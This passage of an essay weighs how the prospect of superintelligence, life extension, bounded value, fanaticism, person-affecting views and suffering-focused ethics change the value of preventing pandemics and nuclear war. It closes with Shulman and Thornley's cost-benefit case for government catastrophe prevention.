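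Another reader asked why the paper gave no probability that ordinary medical research would extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom does model a sharp fall in death rates before the launch, which makes longer pauses worthwhile. In the earlier five-year example, with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause rises from 2.2 years to 7.4. Successful anti-ageing medicine would increase what people lose by dying early, but AI would account for less of that loss. If people could already expect to live 1,000 years, a 50% chance of dying at the transition would halve what they lose by dying just before it. Preventing pandemics would still be worth far more than it is today.

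Access might be very unequal. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined that only about 3,000 billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Their extra years, averaged over the whole population, come to less than five hours per person. At even odds of alignment, the average factor exceeds 1 only if more than about 4% of people receive the 1,000-year treatment. If 10% receive it and everyone else keeps their normal 40 years, the average factor is 1.7.

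Medical treatments often become cheaper, and people who live out a normal lifespan can wait for prices to fall. If a treatment reached everyone 20 years after a good transition, the factor would still be nearly 8. This reply is weaker if a small group controls the AI and has no need to sell to anyone. Another commenter feared that such a group would keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If the transition has a 40% chance of bringing 1,000 good years and a 10% chance of bringing 1,000 years as bad as those are good, the factor falls from 12.5 to 7.5.

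People who never receive the treatment gain nothing from the transition and might die in it, so their own factor is one half. Taken literally, the calculation leads to the ugly conclusion that saving a rich person who will get the treatment is worth 25 times as much as saving a poor person of the same age who won't. Giving priority to the worse off, which Bostrom discusses in relation to timing, would narrow this gap, but a modest weighting wouldn't close it. A funder could reasonably refuse to rank victims by their expected access to medicine and use the average factor for everyone.

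### Whether a thousand years is worth 25 times as much as forty

Few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. Bostrom takes this as evidence that extra years have diminishing value. With his main estimate of how quickly that value diminishes and no discounting, 1,000 years is worth about 11 times as much as 40, instead of 25 times, and the 12.5 in the example falls to 5.4. With his lower and higher estimates, it falls to about 7.7 and 4. These estimates come from choices about ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence about the value of years many centuries into a person's life.

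Some people think a life is complete at about seventy and later years add little, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. On this view, the 30-year-old in the example can gain from the transition only if it makes the years before about seventy better. At even odds, dying just before the transition is then half as bad as dying when no transition is coming. If life after the transition is twice as good, the two deaths are equally bad.

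Bostrom replies that old age now often brings illness and loneliness, so people may be rejecting those rather than long life itself. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Those still alive a year later were willing to give up even less. This is good evidence that many people over seventy want to keep living, but much weaker evidence about whether they would value the year 2900 as highly as next year.

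In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. People who share these doubts should use a much lower factor than 12.5.

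Häggström's objection about consent is a strong argument against launching superintelligence early, but a weak one against preventing pandemics and nuclear war. A government can stop a pandemic without making anyone accept a risk from AI in exchange for a longer life. Prevention keeps people alive whether or not developers go ahead, and they can still vote against the launch or refuse the treatment.

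## Moral views that limit or reverse the value of a vast future

In the running example, an aligned future of 999v counts for about 250 times as much as a future of 4v, because it contains about 250 times as much human life. Many people doubt that value grows in proportion to the amount of life. They may think that once civilisation has lasted a thousand centuries, another thousand would add little. Philosophers call value "bounded" if it can approach some limit but never pass it.

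A simple bounded score for a future of size x, measured in units of v, is

x / (x + 10)

A future of 10v scores 0.5, and no future scores more than 1. Futures of 4v and 999v score 0.29 and 0.99, so the multiplier falls from about 250 to 3.5, before allowing for the chance that alignment fails. (For simplicity, this treats both totals as certain. Scoring every possible length of each future and averaging the results gives 4.2.)

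If the transition comes in 15 years, the nuclear danger that a 50-year project could reduce is divided by 3.06. The prospect of AI would still make the project slightly more valuable if alignment were certain. With an even chance of alignment, a fixed cut of 0.1 percentage points in the danger would be worth 1.7 times as much as without AI, but the project would lose value because 1.7 is less than 3.06. Making the aligned future larger would hardly help, since even an endless one would score only 1.

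The result depends on where the score levels off. The table varies the 10 in the formula, which is the size of a future that gets half the maximum score.

| Future that gets half the maximum score | Multiplier if alignment is certain | Multiplier at even odds | Chance of alignment needed to offset the shorter exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1v | 1.2 | 0.6 | No chance is high enough |
| 10v | 3.5 | 1.7 | 88% |
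| 100v | 24 | 12 | 13% |
| 1,000v | 125 | 63 | 2.4% |
| No limit | 250 | 125 | 1.2% |

A future of 10v is only a thousand years of human life at its present scale. For someone who thinks value levels off over ten thousand years instead, the reversal can hold even if the odds of alignment are fairly poor.

### What the limit applies to

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a limit on the value of the whole universe would make little practical difference. The universe probably contains so much elsewhere that everything humanity could add covers only a short stretch of the curve, which is nearly straight because the curve is smooth. For example, if the rest of the universe already contained 10,000v, the same score would give a multiplier of 227 before accounting for alignment risk.

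A limit on value reduces what is at stake only if it is low and applies to the difference humanity makes. But caring about that difference has a serious drawback, because it can lead a person to prefer one option even when another is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value.

Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, also seems to make the size of the future unimportant. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. Raising them all to 2 improves the average more than adding any number of new people at 1.5. But *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) shows that size does matter if enough other people or animals exist whatever anyone decides. If there are also a trillion animals with a welfare of zero, raising the ten billion people to 2 brings the overall average to about 0.02, whereas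 adding 100 billion people at 1.5 brings it to about 0.14.

With enough bystanders, average utilitarianism ranks outcomes almost as if it added up how far each person's welfare exceeds the bystanders' average. The number of future people then matters a great deal again, but their existence is good only if they live better than the average bystander. On Earth alone, the bystanders include quintillions of insects and other animals at any one time.

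### Tiny chances of enormous value

Bounded value is appealing partly because it seems to block some extreme conclusions. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that an interstellar civilisation could support at least 10⁵² digital lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save an expected 10³⁰ lives. Many people suspect a mistake in any reasoning that lets so small a change outweigh any ordinary good.

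In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability about 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 swaps the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. It is surprisingly hard to say what has gone wrong.

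A person who accepts every swap is "reckless" in Beckstead and Thomas's terms. A "timid" person at some point refuses a tiny extra risk, however large the gain. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Bounded value is the most natural form of timidity, because a payoff near the limit can hardly improve.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) lists the costs of refusing such long shots. One is that the right choice can depend on remote events that nobody can affect, including those in ancient Egypt. The bounded score has this problem if it applies to the whole world. If the world contained nothing else, a certain 4v would score far better than a 1% chance of 999v. But if historians discovered that past civilisations had already produced 1,000v, the 1% chance would score better, although neither option had changed.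 *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2023) defends a version of this argument against two recent objections.

Wilkinson finds fanaticism highly plausible compared with these consequences of rejecting it. Beckstead and Thomas are less comfortable with it, because a reckless person would also give up any finite good for an arbitrarily small chance of an infinite one.

Preventing a pandemic may not be this kind of long shot. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that humanity's survival is neither nearly certain nor nearly hopeless, so prevention slightly changes a middling probability. If p is 3% and alignment has even odds, humanity has a 48.5% chance of an aligned future, and cutting p by 0.1 points raises this to 48.55%. A rule that ignores outcomes with tiny probabilities gives no clear reason to ignore that change. Bounded value may not give one either. If one possible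 future is near the upper limit of value and the other is near a lower limit, a modest but certain benefit adds little value to either, so a tiny shift in their probabilities can still outweigh it.

This reply works for the running example, where the aligned future is likely and only moderately large. It doesn't work for someone whose estimate of the stake comes mostly from a one in a billion chance that aligned AI will lead to a civilisation of Bostrom's size, because that estimate does depend on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

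### If creating happy people adds no value

Nearly all of the 500v stake consists of lives that would never begin if humanity died out. Many people think nobody loses anything when a happy person never comes into existence. One version of this view, the procreation asymmetry, holds that adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse.

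*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that the loss to existing people remains. Before any discounting, a 50% chance of 1,000-year lives multiplies that loss by 12.5. A more moderate view might give future happy lives 1% of the usual weight. The stake would then be about 10v with a transition, split evenly between existing and future people, and 0.44v without one, so the transition would multiply the stake by about 23.

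The asymmetry may also seem to favour extinction, because it counts future misery against survival but gives no weight to future happiness. If the misery amounted to more than 1% of the 500v, it would outweigh the 5v that existing people stand to gain.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, rejects this argument. It assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall, and people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to deny that. One of his examples compares three outcomes:

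| Outcome | Afryea's lifetime welfare | Beom-seok's lifetime welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B is no worse than A, because it only adds a life worth living. C is better than B, because the same two people have more welfare in total and share it equally. So C can't be worse than A, even though Afryea is worse off in C and the only other difference is the addition of Beom-seok's life, which is supposedly neutral. If neutral additions can offset a loss in this way, adding happy future people might offset the misery of others.

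Mogensen finds the same flaw in David Benatar's argument that it is always better never to be born. Benatar accepts that a life of uninterrupted mild pleasure is no worse than never existing. A life with much greater pleasure and a little pain is surely better than that one, so it can't be worse than never existing either.

Neutral lives can also cancel good things, which is a problem for defending survival on this basis. Suppose Afryea's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and Beom-seok comes into existence with a welfare of 1. It would be better if both had 5, but even that would be no better than Afryea existing alone with 5. The first outcome is therefore also no better than Afryea existing alone, despite Afryea's gain. By the same reasoning, the new lives that follow a rescue might cancel the benefit to the people rescued, and we couldn't then say that survival was better than extinction.

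That seems to rule out too much, since it would also mean that no one could say it is better to save a child who will later have children. The philosopher John Broome, whose work Mogensen builds on, takes this sort of cancelling as a reason to reject the idea that happy lives are neutral.

Critical-level utilitarianism is a compromise that subtracts a fixed critical level from the welfare of each life. This can increase the multiplier. If an average life today has a welfare of 1 and the critical level is 0.8, a century at the present scale is worth only 0.2v. If lives after the transition are twice as good, a century is worth 1.2v, six times as much. But lives below the critical level count against the future. Mogensen cites Robin Hanson's prediction of an economy that relies heavily on copied minds, some of which would exist for only the minutes or hours needed to complete a single task.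 Enough of these short-lived copies could make the total negative, even if each one enjoyed its life.

### Futures that are bad on balance

A safe and prosperous civilisation could also cause enormous suffering. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, a guest post for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) expects moral errors after the transition to destroy more value than extinction. People already keep tens of billions of farm animals in terrible conditions and might treat digital minds just as badly. The blogger worries even more about wild animals, because most people would end factory farming if it were easy but want to preserve nature, including its starvation, disease and predation.

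Suppose that each century after an aligned transition contains enough suffering to be worth −0.1v. V_A is then about −100v, and at even odds of alignment the stake is −50v. Cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would lower the expected value of the long-run future by 0.05v. If centuries without a transition were equally bad, the same cut would lower it by 0.0004v. The multiplier is still 125, but it now increases the expected loss from survival.

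People who give priority to reducing suffering can reach this conclusion even if they expect most futures to be happy. Suppose an aligned future is worth 999v unless it goes badly, in which case it contains an equal amount of suffering. If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, the stake is negative when the chance of the bad outcome exceeds

1 / (1 + w)

That chance is 50% if good and bad count equally. In draft work that allows for moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bad things deserve around four to ten times as much weight as good things, which lowers the threshold to between 9% and 20%. It falls much further if good has an upper limit and bad has none. On the bounded score, even the best future scores below 1, so a one in a thousand chance of a future that scores −999 is enough to cancel out the value of the best future.

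Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect. Suppose survival has an 80% chance of leading to 100v and a 20% chance of leading to −200v, so its expected value is 40v. On a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a cautious person starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by some function of its probability. If the function squares the probability, survival is worth

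−200v + 0.64 × 300v = −8v

and extinction, at zero, comes out ahead. Richard Pettigrew has drawn that conclusion from a version of Buchak's view that decisions about future people call for great caution. Mogensen criticises both the view and Pettigrew's model.

Most pandemics and wars that could end humanity would not end suffering on Earth. If wild animals' lives were worth −0.0001v per century in total, they would add up to −1,000v over another billion years. A surviving civilisation might reduce that suffering, but it might also spread it to other planets, so this consideration can count for or against preventing extinction.

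Aligned AI may make bad futures less likely, for instance by producing meat more cheaply than farms do or helping people work out which digital minds can suffer. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that leaders would follow an AI's moral advice if they found it strange, but suggests building AI systems that reflect on moral questions and care about the answers. In the example above, extinction could raise the expected value of the long-run future from −50v only to zero, while learning to treat animals and digital minds well could raise it to about 500v. A negative estimate of V_A is therefore a strong reason to try to change what happens after the transition.

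It also doesn't give anyone permission to cause a catastrophe or allow one to happen. An expected value calculation leaves out the rights of the people who would die and the duty not to kill them. Doctors, for example, treat patients without estimating how many animals their descendants will eat. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people alive today count too, and that they generally favour work on survival.

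### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments don't have to settle any of these disputes before paying to prevent catastrophes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley evaluate prevention with the method that US agencies use for road safety and pollution rules. Their package includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

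They calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

- The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least five ninths of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.
- At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
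- If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the package passes the test even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, the department's main estimate of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

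The size of the cut is a judgement that nobody can test directly. Using Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the total risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at about 1.85% per decade, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of it. Excluding AI, the same estimates imply a risk of about 0.8%, and the cut would remove an eighth of that. Both reductions seem achievable. But if the total risk were ten times lower than they think, the package would have to remove about a third of it to break even.

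The case for the pandemic measures is stronger, because it can rest on preventing a disaster like Covid-19. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the projected cost of the measures. Pandemics this bad have struck about once a century, so that cut would mean preventing one in five of them.

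None of this depends on AI raising the value of a life. The dollar figures come mostly from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, and they don't assume that anyone will live for 1,000 years. An early transition could still reduce the benefits of the slower measures.

Shulman and Thornley also think this argument suits democratic politics better than one based on the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Taken seriously, that second argument could justify cutting pensions and medical care to fund sealed underground colonies, or to pay researchers not to develop slightly risky technologies, and voters would not tolerate that for long. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. It would leave out some projects that do little for people alive today, especially refuges to help civilisation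 recover from a catastrophe. They want governments to fund those too, as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future.
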